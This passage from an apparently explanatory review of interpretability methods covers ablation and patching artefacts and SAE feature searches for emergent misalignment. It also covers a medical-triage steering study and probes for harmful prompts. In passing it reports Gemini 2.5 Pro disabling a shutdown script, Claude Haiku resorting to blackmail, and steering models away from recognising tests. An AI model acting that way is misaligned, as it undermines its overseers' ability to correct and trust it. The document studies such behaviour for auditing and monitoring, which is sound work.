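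The test that best matched the original hypothesis ablated connections at specific positions, and its median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit outperforms the whole model, which suggests that the ablation removed something that normally suppresses the answer. Scores also varied greatly between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

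The type of ablation can also affect which connections appear to matter. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny model compiled from a known program rather than trained. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore changed nothing, while setting it to zero destroyed information that the program needed. Earlier researchers had included this connection in the "correct" circuit and marked down three automated methods for missing it, even though those methods had replaced activations with ones from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define the correct circuit, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

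The same could happen with the painkiller chatbot. If every test prompt asks about medicine, ablating with averages preserves the signal that the topic is medical. The resulting circuit might show how the chatbot chooses a dose but leave out the components that recognise a medical question, which someone designing a monitor might need.

### Activations outside the model's normal range

Some replacements also put the model into a state it never reached in training. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting a prompt before patching. One adds random noise to the numbers that represent a key phrase, and the other replaces the phrase with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

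On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, corrupting the prompt with noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, which seemed to locate where the model recalls the fact. The peak was hardly visible when the researchers swapped words instead. It was two to five times higher with noise than with word swaps, depending on how many layers they patched together. Patching three, five or ten layers together also inflated the result, making the joint effect at the peak 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the separate effects.

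In the name-completion task, Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise had disrupted the model itself. The three attention heads that copy the right name normally give it 0.58 of their attention. A word swap kept this pattern but reversed the two names, while noise made the heads split their attention almost evenly between them (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the components that normally direct these heads brought back the model's preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Noise also made a head that helps with the task look harmful. However, noise doesn't always exaggerate effects, since word swaps produced the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks.

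Zhang and Nanda recommend word swaps wherever a suitable word exists. Rushing and Nanda suggest either freezing the normalization during the intervention or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the residual stream most. They also suggest path patching, which changes an activation only along chosen connections. For searches such as DAS, Makelov and colleagues recommend the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through it.

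These precautions reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Both prompts in the chatbot example were ordinary, yet patching along the diagonal combined parts of their activations into an activation that no prompt produces. A developer should therefore check the patched activation as well as the prompts. In the example, the second number is 1 after the patch but 0 on every real prompt, a clear sign that the patched activation is unrealistic.

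Steering is especially likely to push activations outside their normal range. It often needs extreme amplification, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest this may be partly because layers correct each other, with the next layer cancelling part of a moderate change. A larger change may overcome this correction, but it also moves the activation further from those that occurred in training. If the chatbot then behaves differently, the cause may be the size of the change rather than the feature's normal role. Adding a random direction of the same size would help separate these explanations.

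### When a later stage confirms an earlier mistake

In the worked example with invented numbers, ablation passed 75% of the causal features that reached it and 5% of the 98 non-causal ones, for a precision of 63%. If artefacts raise the pass rate for non-causal features to 30%, ablation passes 29.4 of them instead of 4.9, and precision falls to 22%. If self-repair also halves the share of causal features that pass, precision falls to 12.5% and the pipeline's recall drops from 42% to 21%, even though every feature on the list has passed a causal test.

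Testing on new prompts does not rule out a patching artefact. The MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues found kept its effect on new names and templates. The bootstrap resampling that Méloux and colleagues recommend would not reveal an artefact either, because every repetition uses the same intervention and can reproduce the same artefact.

Agreement between stages is weakest as evidence when they share a method. DAS selects a direction because patching along it changes the output, so a second patch along the same direction will almost certainly change it too. Attribution estimates the effect of patching, so agreement between the two shows that the estimate is accurate, but not that patching has measured what happens in ordinary runs. If both use noisy prompts, both can identify the same wrong layer.

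Different stages can also produce the same false negative. Attribution can give an important attention head a low score because its response curve is flat, and ablating the head can then show little effect because later layers compensate. These errors have different causes, but both can affect important components, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. An auditor who treated the two results as independent evidence would be too confident that the head is unimportant.

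A second test provides stronger confirmation when it would fail in different circumstances from the first. If DAS finds a direction in one of the chatbot's MLPs, the developer can replace the MLP's whole activation with the one from a prompt that differs only in the brand name. If the dose doesn't change, the developer should not report that this MLP carries the information, however often patching along the direction has worked.

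## Missed features: OpenAI's search for the causes of misaligned answers

A causal test can only confirm or reject the features that researchers choose to test. OpenAI's researchers faced this limit when they looked for the features behind a model's harmful answers. Their dictionaries typically hold about two million features, too many to test one by one, so they needed a shortlist. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) compares two ways of choosing 100 features for the shortlist.

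### How the search worked

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further on a small, specialised dataset) on bad advice about one subject can start giving malicious answers about others. They used a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. It gave both misaligned and acceptable answers to some prompts, so they collected 35 pairs of answers, one of each kind to the same prompt.

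OpenAI's researchers ranked the dictionary's features, kept the top 100 and steered with each one separately. They subtracted the feature's direction in the misaligned model to see whether the answers improved, and added it in a separate, well-behaved model to see whether the answers got worse. GPT-5 then graded the new answers.

Steering is the compute-intensive step. In an earlier version of the search, described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) measured misalignment with 44 prompts. At one answer per prompt, steering both models with two million features would produce 176 million answers, and a model would have to grade them all. Steering with 100 features would produce 8,800.

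Grading can also miss causes of misalignment. GPT-5 graded answers with a rubric from the earlier study, which counts an answer as misaligned if it shows an intent to harm or promotes illegal or unethical acts. A feature that made the painkiller chatbot carelessly overstate a dose, without malice, might go undetected. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with the feature that most increased misalignment, it recommended something illegal in 54% of the relevant tests, but its rate of factual errors stayed at 0%.

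### Two ways to choose 100 features

Wang and colleagues had ranked features by activation difference, which is how much a feature's average activation on the same prompts rose after fine-tuning. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the features that change most do not necessarily cause the behaviour. The method also needs two closely related models, only one of which behaves badly.

Their alternative, attribution difference, needs only the misaligned model. At each token of the prompt, a feature with direction d gets a score for a given answer:

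score = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at that token, and ā is the average activation over a wide range of prompts. The gradient g measures how the answer's loss changes with the activation, and less probable answers have higher loss. A feature usually scores highly if it is unusually active on the prompt and raising it would make the answer more probable. The score is a first-order estimate, so it can be wrong where the loss curve is flat. The researchers subtract the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one, then average over tokens and pairs.

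Suppose that fine-tuning the painkiller chatbot raised "medication doses" from 1 to 5 and "reckless encouragement" from 1 to 1.5. "Medication doses" ranks far higher by activation difference (4 versus 0.5). Suppose also that "medication doses" is 5 above its average on the prompt, and that each unit adds 0.3 to the log-probability of both the dangerous answer and the safe one. Its attribution difference is then 5 × (0.3 − 0.3) = 0. If "reckless encouragement" is 1.5 above its average, and each unit adds 0.4 to the log-probability of the dangerous answer and subtracts 0.2 from that of the safe one, its attribution difference is 1.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.9.

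In the experiment, the attribution shortlist contained more features that could steer a model toward or away from misalignment, and its 100 features had a larger average effect. The same happened in a second case, for which the researchers collected 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. As a control, they measured the typical range of effects from steering with random features.

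The same feature ranked first by attribution in both cases. It also produced each behaviour more strongly than any other feature on either shortlist, with a 53% increase in misalignment and a 40% increase in undesirable validation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature because steering with it led to aggressive, inflammatory answers. Chance is unlikely to explain this result, since noise in 35 pairs of answers would rarely select the same feature, out of about two million, as noise in 148 pairs about something else.

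Work on smaller open models also favours attribution. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tried to predict whether ablating a single feature would raise or lower the probability of an answer. Gradients gave the right direction in 91–97% of cases. A linear probe fitted to activations and outputs on ordinary prompts was right in only 17–35%. That is worse than guessing, probably in part because the probe read only the final token and so predicted no change for features that were active only on earlier tokens.

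Guo and colleagues also prove, more generally, that two models can behave identically on all ordinary prompts and still react differently when someone pushes an activation in a direction that those prompts never varied. Steering often pushes activations in such directions, so a correlation between a feature and a behaviour isn't enough to determine what steering with the feature will do.

### Causes outside the shortlist

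The steering results are good evidence that some features control the behaviour, and they show that the activation shortlist missed some of these features. Each list had 100 features. If, to use invented numbers, 40 on the attribution list could steer the model and only 25 on the activation list could, the activation list must have missed at least 15 of the 40. But the comparison doesn't show how many causes both lists missed.

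The earlier study allows a closer look because Wang and colleagues tested more features, the 1,000 whose activation rose most. The table lists the ten that produced the most misalignment in GPT-4o. The second column gives each feature's rank on the prompts that bring out the behaviour. The third gives its rank when the researchers used only examples from the fine-tuning data, as an auditor might have to if nobody had yet noticed the behaviour.

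| Feature | Rank on test prompts | Rank on fine-tuning data | Misalignment score when strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 | 57% |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 | 43% |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 | 38% |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 | 23% |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 | 15% |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 | 9% |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 | 8% |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 | 7% |
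| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 | 6% |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 | 6% |

A shortlist of 100 would have dropped six of the ten. The four strongest would have stayed on the list under either ranking, so the omissions would have mattered little to a developer who only wanted an effective way to suppress the behaviour, but more to an auditor trying to find everything that fine-tuning had changed. The "scathing reviews" feature barely affected overall misalignment, but strengthening it raised the score for ranking résumés incorrectly to 77%. None of the other nine raised that score above 30%.

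The list of 1,000 features covered less than 0.05% of the dictionary, and the researchers narrowed it further before choosing the final ten. They steered with all 1,000 at one fixed strength, kept the 40 with the most effect, and adjusted the strength only for those 40. This step could have eliminated a feature that works best at a different strength.

Ranking features by how much their activation rose also excludes every feature that became less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports a search of the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. Strengthening one of them, the "assistant persona" feature, brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Weakening many of the features that best repaired misaligned models did little to make a normal model misbehave. These features seem to protect against misalignment, and fine-tuning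 had suppressed them.

Attribution could find some protective features, because the formula also gives a high score to a feature that is less active than average if increasing its activity would make the bad answer less probable. But these features would have failed the steering tests that followed, because Dupre la Tour and Mossing weakened features in the misaligned model and strengthened them in the well-behaved one, and testing a protective feature requires the opposite. Their attribution scores also cover only the prompt tokens, so they can miss a feature that becomes active only once the model starts writing its answer.

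Another way to look for missed causes is to remove the known ones and see how much misalignment remains. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) describes a partial replication on Llama and Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. The researchers shortlisted 200 of 131,072 features and selected ten that seemed relevant to misalignment. Ablating the ten together made misaligned answers much less common but did not eliminate them. The remaining misaligned answers could come from features outside the shortlist, from other layers (the researchers intervened in only one), or from self-repair. The amount of remaining misalignment is therefore a poor guide to how many features were missed.

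A partial list of causes can still be useful. When Wang and colleagues made 5% of the fine-tuning data incorrect, the toxic persona feature became more active even though their behavioural test found no misalignment. A developer monitoring that feature would have had an early warning, even if the search had missed other causes.

### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose OpenAI's researchers wanted to know how many causes lie outside their shortlist. They pick 300 of the remaining features at random, steer with each, and find that none has an effect. If a proportion p of the untested features were causes, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound:

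(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

If a sample of n contains no cases, and n is more than about 30, the upper bound is roughly 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials in which nobody had a particular side effect.

One percent of two million is 20,000, so the researchers could say with 95% confidence only that they had missed no more than about 20,000 features. The true number might be zero. If it were 50, a random sample of 300 would have less than a 1% chance of including even one of them, so a null result would have been almost certain. Lowering the bound to 100 missed features would take a sample of 60,000.

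The calculation also assumes that steering reveals every real cause. Under the same guidance on drug trials, reviewers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects, and that question applies here too. If steering at a fixed strength reveals only 75% of causes, the bound rises to about 1.3%, or 27,000 features. The researchers would also need to decide in advance how large an effect must be to count. If they used the same 300 features to estimate the normal range of random effects, a real cause among them would widen that range instead of standing out from it.

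A targeted sample is much more likely to find a missed cause. Suppose there are 50 missed causes, and 30 of them are among the next 10,000 features in the attribution ranking. A random sample of 300 from those 10,000 would have about a 59% chance of including at least one. If it found none, the upper bound for that group would be 1% of 10,000, or 100 features. This bound would not cover the other 1.99 million features, which would need their own sample or an argument that low-ranked features are rarely causes. The table gives some support for that argument, since four of the ten strongest features ranked in the first 100 and none ranked below 573.

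It would also help to sample separately from two groups of features that the original ranking is known to miss, those that became less active after fine-tuning and those that are active only during the answer. If the researchers found something in either group, they would know where to look next. A null result would apply to a group small enough for the bound to be informative.

### Labels as another filter

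OpenAI's researchers steered the model with features before interpreting them, so a misleading label could not remove a cause from the list. An auditor who doesn't yet know what behaviour to look for can't grade steered answers for it, and may have to choose which features to test by reading their labels. Wang and colleagues suggest this kind of search, in which an auditor interprets each feature near the top of the ranking.

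GPT-5 summarised the passages that most activate the provocative feature as "long-form political argumentation", with references to civic policy and ideological conflict. An auditor scanning such labels for signs of malice could easily miss this feature, even though it was the strongest cause on either shortlist. The words the feature makes more probable, including "outrage" and "evil", would have been a better clue.

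Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that this gap is common in Google's Gemma 2 models. They gave each feature two scores. The input score measures how well the words that activate the feature match the words it promotes, and the output score measures how much strengthening the feature raises the probability of the words it promotes. Few features scored highly on both. One feature that responds to "primary" had almost no effect when strengthened moderately, and made the model repeat "school" when strengthened a lot. Computing an output score takes a single run on a neutral prompt, so it is a quick way to screen features before a full steering test.

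Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective as in earlier published results. The improvement over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered results was smaller. Scores on a steering benchmark rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. The filter does not always help. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested selecting features by descriptions of both what activates them and how they affect the output. It reports that, across different cut-offs, this method beat the output-score filter by 30.5% and no filter by 23.2%. The output-score filter therefore did slightly worse there than keeping every feature.

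Researchers usually check labels automatically, by scoring how well a second language model can use a label to predict where the feature will be active. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues measured how much these scores depend on choices that should not matter much (*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, ICML 2026). They varied the text collection, the random draw of passages, the model that writes the label and the label's wording, and compared the results with the effect of changing the dictionary's architecture.

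For all four scoring methods and both models tested, the pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variation than the architecture did. With one common method on Pythia-160M, a small open model, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the architecture for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly steady, which hid large changes in individual features. With three of the four methods, the ten best-scoring features from two different draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or less.

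An auditor who tested only the features with the best-scoring labels would therefore be choosing partly at random. The labels may be more dependable than their scores, since their meaning stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot. Rewording a label also had little effect under most of the methods. van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on several random draws and treating any selection of features cautiously unless the overlap is at least twice what chance would give. They used one scoring model and examined one layer of each language model, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

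### Downstream connections

Even a stable label may describe only what activates a feature. The usual descriptions barely helped Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's test of whether it could pick out the feature that changes a model's answer. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) then added a list of the later features that each candidate feeds into, in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*. They ranked these later features by connection strength, weighted by how the two features are active together on real text, so a connection the model seldom uses counts for little.

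| What Opus received about each feature | Normalised rank (0 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|
| Passages that most activate it | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Passages, plus downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five candidates, guessing would rank the right feature third on average. A score of 0.457 corresponds to an average rank of about 2.8, and 0.355 to about 2.4. The gain is modest, and because the test had only ten groups, one or two easy ones could account for much of it. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

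Downstream connections also distinguished the one "desperation" feature that made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail. It fed into features that seemed to concern experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the other candidates fed into features for discussing desperation. An auditor could use the same information to decide which untested features to sample first. But researchers interpret the downstream features mainly from those features' labels, so one misleading label could lead the auditor to misjudge every feature that feeds into it.

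## Detection without correction: an experiment on medical triage

OpenAI's researchers found features they could steer to change a model's answers. Basu, Patel and colleagues had much less success on a medical task in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), although they could read the relevant information from their model's activations almost perfectly.

The task was triage, or deciding which patients need urgent attention. The researchers gave two language models 400 short cases and asked whether each contained a clinical hazard. A physician had written half of the cases, and the rest were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged every case and found that 144 contained a hazard and 256 were benign.

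### What the probe read and what the models answered

Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the benign cases. Steerling-8B routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, which researchers can adjust directly. It flagged 51 of the hazards (35%) and raised false alarms on 78 of the benign cases.

Basu and colleagues then trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, on each of Qwen's 28 layers. On cases it wasn't trained on, the best probe, at layer 23, had a 98.2% chance of scoring a random hazard above a random benign case, a measure called the AUROC. The researchers subtracted Qwen's 45% from this and reported a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. The probe's accuracy allows a fairer comparison. It classified 385 of the 400 cases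 correctly. Even if all 15 errors were missed hazards, it caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%.

Part of the remaining gap came from the scoring. A program searched the models' answers for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor", so it counted "contact the patient's healthcare provider" as a miss. A broader set of phrases raised Qwen's detections from 65 to 105, removing half of its 79 apparent misses. In addition, 21 of the hazards concerned privacy, and a good answer to those might contain none of the phrases.

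The probe's success is also weaker evidence of what Qwen "knows" than it seems. A probe on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text, made only three more errors than the one on layer 23, so the words in the cases may have been enough to separate most hazards from benign messages. The hazards and benign cases also came largely from different sources. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages, so a classifier that recognised only the source would be right 80% of the time. The probe did much better than that, but differences in writing style could still account for some of its accuracy.

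### Four attempts to correct the answers

In the first method, Basu and colleagues chose the 20 Steerling concepts most associated with each case's type of hazard and set them to a fixed level.

For the second method, they trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Qwen's activations at layer 14 and found 3,695 whose activity differed significantly between hazards and benign cases. They then fixed the top 20 at their average level in the hazards Qwen had detected, or at twice that level.

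The third and fourth methods both added a direction to the activation at the last token. The direction was the difference between the average activation for detected hazards and the average for missed ones. Basu and colleagues call the method at layer 22 activation patching and the one at layer 23 a truthfulness separator vector, but the layer is the main difference between them. The similar results from the two methods are therefore not independent confirmation of each other.

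| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard SAE features, either level | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, random SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
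| Qwen, separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

(The Steerling figures cover only the cases that a physician wrote.)

Setting Steerling's hazard concepts to zero corrected missed hazards about as well as raising them, or better, even though removing those concepts should not help a model detect hazards. Steering random concepts corrected even more misses, so the steering probably just disturbed the model.

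The separator vector did best, but Basu and colleagues computed it from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, so some of the gain may not carry over to new cases. They also counted changes only among hazards, but steering towards urgent advice could add false alarms among benign cases, which outnumbered hazards by nearly 16 to 1 in the real messages.

Patching, the separator vector and a random direction each broke as many answers as they corrected at strength 1. The researchers sampled Qwen's original answers with some randomness but generated the steered answers by always taking the most probable token. That difference alone could have changed a few answers.

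### Where the SAE method failed

The SAE method failed somewhere between finding the 3,695 associated features and changing Qwen's answers. The researchers may have steered with the wrong features. They chose features that distinguish hazards from benign cases, but the detected and missed cases were all hazards, so those features may have been about equally active in both. This was true of the concepts they selected in Steerling, whose average activation was 0.053 in detected hazards and 0.051 in missed ones. The painkiller chatbot might likewise have a feature for "dangerous dose" that is just as active when it fails to warn the user as when it warns them. Raising that feature to its level in the answers with warnings would then change almost nothing.

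The dictionary was also poor. Basu and colleagues trained it on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four per feature. About 1,455 features were active on each token, so 20 features were a small part of each activation. Anthropic's much larger dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had about 235 active features per token.

The push may also have been too weak. Doubling the features' level had no effect, but the researchers tried nothing stronger. With the separator vector, corrections minus breaks rose from 0 at strength 1 to 10 at strength 5 and 15 at strength 10, so a strength above 10 might have helped more.

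Reconstruction error could also have interfered, because the method replaces the original activation with the SAE's version. The study gives no figure for this error. A reconstruction bad enough to damage Qwen's reasoning should have caused it to lose some correct detections, but it lost none. The part the SAE failed to reconstruct could still have contained the information that mattered for the answer.

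Basu and colleagues favour another explanation, that later layers compensated for the change and the model did not use the information. But such self-repair is usually partial and is unlikely to have cancelled all 432 interventions. Even a small change to activations usually alters some wording in a long answer. The researchers don't report how much the activations changed, so a bug in the code that applied the edit is also possible.

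The random controls help separate some of these explanations for the other methods but not for the SAE. In Steerling, the random control shows that the hazard concepts had no specific benefit. At strength 5, the separator vector had a net gain of 10 and a random direction had a net gain of −6, so the direction mattered. Random SAE features had the same null result as hazard features, which is equally consistent with the features being wrong, the steering being too weak or the edit failing.

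A few more tests could distinguish these explanations. Steering with a feature already known to change Qwen's wording would show whether the edit worked. Running the model on the SAE's reconstruction without changing any features would isolate the effect of reconstruction error. Measuring the probability of urgent phrases, instead of only whether they appeared, would reveal steering effects too weak to change the answer.

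### Locating a sign error and changing it

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, took this last kind of measurement on mathematical errors in five open models. One model, Qwen-2.5-72B, calculated a determinant (a number computed from a grid of numbers) as 323 instead of 83 because it wrote a minus where it needed a plus. The rest of its arithmetic was correct. A sign error like this is an unusually clean target because it has a known position and only two possible answers.

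The models attempted 18,145 problems on determinants or integration by parts, a calculus method. They got 9,765 wrong, and 1,528 of those had a sign error that the researchers could use. The researchers added 1,725 correct answers for comparison, for a total of 3,253 cases. They used 1,000 for discovery and held back the other 2,253.

The pipeline has ten stages, numbered 0 to 9. Stage 0 is a control on plain subtraction, and stages 1 and 2 search for the layers that write the sign. Stage 3 selects the late layers with the highest attribution, and a person reviews the list. The researchers then freeze the list, so the causal tests in stages 4 to 9 can act only on those layers and on control layers chosen by a fixed rule. This prevents the researchers from trying many layers and reporting the ones that happen to respond. They also recorded up to six predictions per model, with numerical pass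 marks, before scoring that model's held-out cases. Of the 29 predictions with a pass mark, 23 succeeded.

| Stage | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct answers to plain subtractions | 237 of 240 |
| 1 | Clear determinant errors whose sign settled in the last quarter of the layers | 677 of 703 |
| 5 | Errors that weakened more when they ablated the target layers than when they ablated random ones | Mistral 44 of 142, Gemma 33 of 126, Phi-4 7 of 150 |
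| 6 | Errors that changed sign when they subtracted a "minus" direction at the best single layer | Llama 32 of 204, Gemma 18 of 215, Mistral 6 of 223, Qwen 1 of 143 |
| 8 | Wrong minus signs that changed when they subtracted it at two layers | 294 of 923 |

(The results for stages 5 and 6 are for determinants. Phi-4 is missing from stage 6 because the researchers used much higher doses on it.)

In stage 7, replacing an activation in a failed run with the average from correct runs repaired almost nothing. In stage 8, a random direction of the same size as the real one changed only 1 of the 923 signs. The real direction clearly had an effect, but how much it helped depended on the model.

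| Model | Wrong minus signs changed, determinants | Wrong minus signs changed, integration | Correct minus signs broken, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 62 of 185 | 69 of 91 | 178 of 261 |
| Llama-3.3 | 42 of 121 | 21 of 26 | 155 of 162 |
| Gemma-3 | 33 of 84 | 33 of 61 | 138 of 301 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 11 of 39 | 13 of 35 | 66 of 209 |
| Phi-4 | 6 of 173 | 4 of 108 | 2 of 306 |

The intervention changed 294 wrong signs but broke 539 correct ones. The direction represents "minus" whether or not the minus is correct. A developer who found a "high dose" direction in the painkiller chatbot would have the same problem. Subtracting it might remove some dangerous doses, but it could also make correct ones too low to work.

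Phi-4 hardly responded to steering, although its sign errors settled late at least as consistently as those of any other model. This is because it strongly preferred the wrong sign, with a typical lead on determinants of 17.8 logits, or odds of about 54 million to one. Steering lowered the lead by 8.8 logits on average, which would still leave odds of about 8,000 to one. A test that recorded only the final sign would show no effect. Even when the researchers adjusted the dose for each case, only about half of the signs changed.

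Agarwal and colleagues conclude that knowing where a model makes a decision does not guarantee control over it. Their measure of location is loose, though, because it records only whether the sign settles in the last quarter of the layers. In Phi-4 about 15 layers contribute to the sign, so one could argue that they found when the decision happens but didn't narrow it down to a few components. They also suggest that layers that always push towards minus are easier to steer than layers that amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen. Their results don't fit this well, since Llama, their clearest amplifier, responded more than Qwen, their clearest example of a fixed push.

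Freezing the target layers made steering less effective in Gemma. The frozen plan was to steer at layers 55 and 58, where steering changed 18 of 66 errors. Layers 58 and 60 looked better on the held-out data, and the higher figures in the table come from steering there. Because that pair was not the frozen one, those figures lack the protection that freezing provides.

Earlier work had already shown a gap between finding where a model stores a fact and being able to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used causal tracing, which restores activations in a corrupted run to locate a stored fact. The results did not indicate which layer would be best to edit when replacing that fact with a new one. In one variant of the editing task, the tracing results were related to editing success, but knowing which layer had been edited predicted success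 far better.

### The case for simpler methods

If reading a model is easier than changing it, and every extra stage can lose information, a developer may do better with a simple method they can test directly on the task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to this view in 2025, partly because of its disappointing results with SAEs.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and their colleagues on that team tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They tested their classifiers on 3,850 prompts from new datasets, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards) absent from the training data. They expected a classifier based on a few SAE features to perform best on these prompts because it would rely on the relevant concepts rather than incidental patterns.

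A linear probe on the original activations generalized better than the classifiers built on SAE features, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. A classifier using about 20 features did fit it, but performed distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training a probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations lowered AUROC by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on new ones, so a developer who checked the SAE only on familiar data would have thought the loss negligible.

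Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found much the same across many datasets, including ones with few examples or wrong labels. SAE classifiers occasionally did better than simpler methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough simple method to compare them with.

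*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* generalises such results into a policy of trying the simplest methods first and judging them by how well they perform on a task that matters. In its main example, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests, which raised the measured rate of misalignment from 0% to about 8%. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better.

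In another case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team did not need to look inside the model, but reading its written reasoning will work less often as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

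The best argument for the policy is that a score on the final task already reflects the effect of every error in the pipeline. A team that tests its whole method on new cases doesn't need to know each stage's recall or how the misses overlap. By contrast, nobody knows how to convert an SAE's reconstruction error into a probability that it will miss something important.

Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objects that these experiments do not test the main claims for SAEs. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalize better to new data. Marks thinks interpretability is most useful when no available data separates the right cue from the wrong one, as when the profession classifier relied on gender. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also works well on that task, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

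*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns instead that judging research by task scores favours whatever beats the simple methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. DeepMind's team still recommends SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues made such a discovery when an SAE feature for question marks revealed that only their harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this difference before training the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to treat a question mark as a sign that a prompt was harmless.

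### What a direct probe avoids and what it keeps

The triage study supports using a probe. The best steering method corrected 19 of the 79 cases in which Qwen appeared to miss a hazard. The layer 23 probe made 15 errors across all 400 cases, so it must have flagged at least 64 of those 79. Basu and colleagues suggest using such a probe to send cases to a person for review instead of trying to correct the model.

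A probe has far fewer steps that can fail. It reads the original activation, so it does not depend on whether a dictionary contains the right feature or whether that feature has an accurate label. It needs no attribution, and it leaves the model unchanged, so it cannot create a patching artefact.

However, a probe inherits any error in its training labels. If the painkiller chatbot's developer labels only overdoses as dangerous, the probe may never learn to recognise a harmful combination of drugs. Asking three physicians to agree on each case, as Basu and colleagues did, removes many individual mistakes but not those that all three make.

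A probe can also perform worse on new data, for example if it has learned to recognise physicians' writing style. Even if it works equally well on new data, a smaller share of its alarms will be correct when hazards are rarer. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hazards and wrongly flags 5% of benign cases. With the study's mix of cases, about 91% of its alarms would be correct. Among 1,000 messages with 6% hazards, as in the real half of the data, it would raise 54 correct alarms and 47 false ones.

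An accurate probe does not explain why a model gave its answer, either. The first-layer probe did almost as well as the best one, so much of what both detected may have been just the patient's words. A direction that classifies well also does not necessarily work for steering. In the discussion that Marks joined, another researcher reported that directions from linear probes were excellent for classification but useless for steering or ablation, and that the difference between two groups' average activations worked much better for both. Basu and colleagues built their separator vector from such a difference, and it still left 60 of the 79 misses uncorrected.

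A probe is therefore best suited to monitoring a known problem. An incident investigator needs a cause as well as a warning, and an auditor looking for an unknown flaw has no labelled examples to train a probe on.

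## Whole audits: planted goals and the review of Claude Opus 4.6

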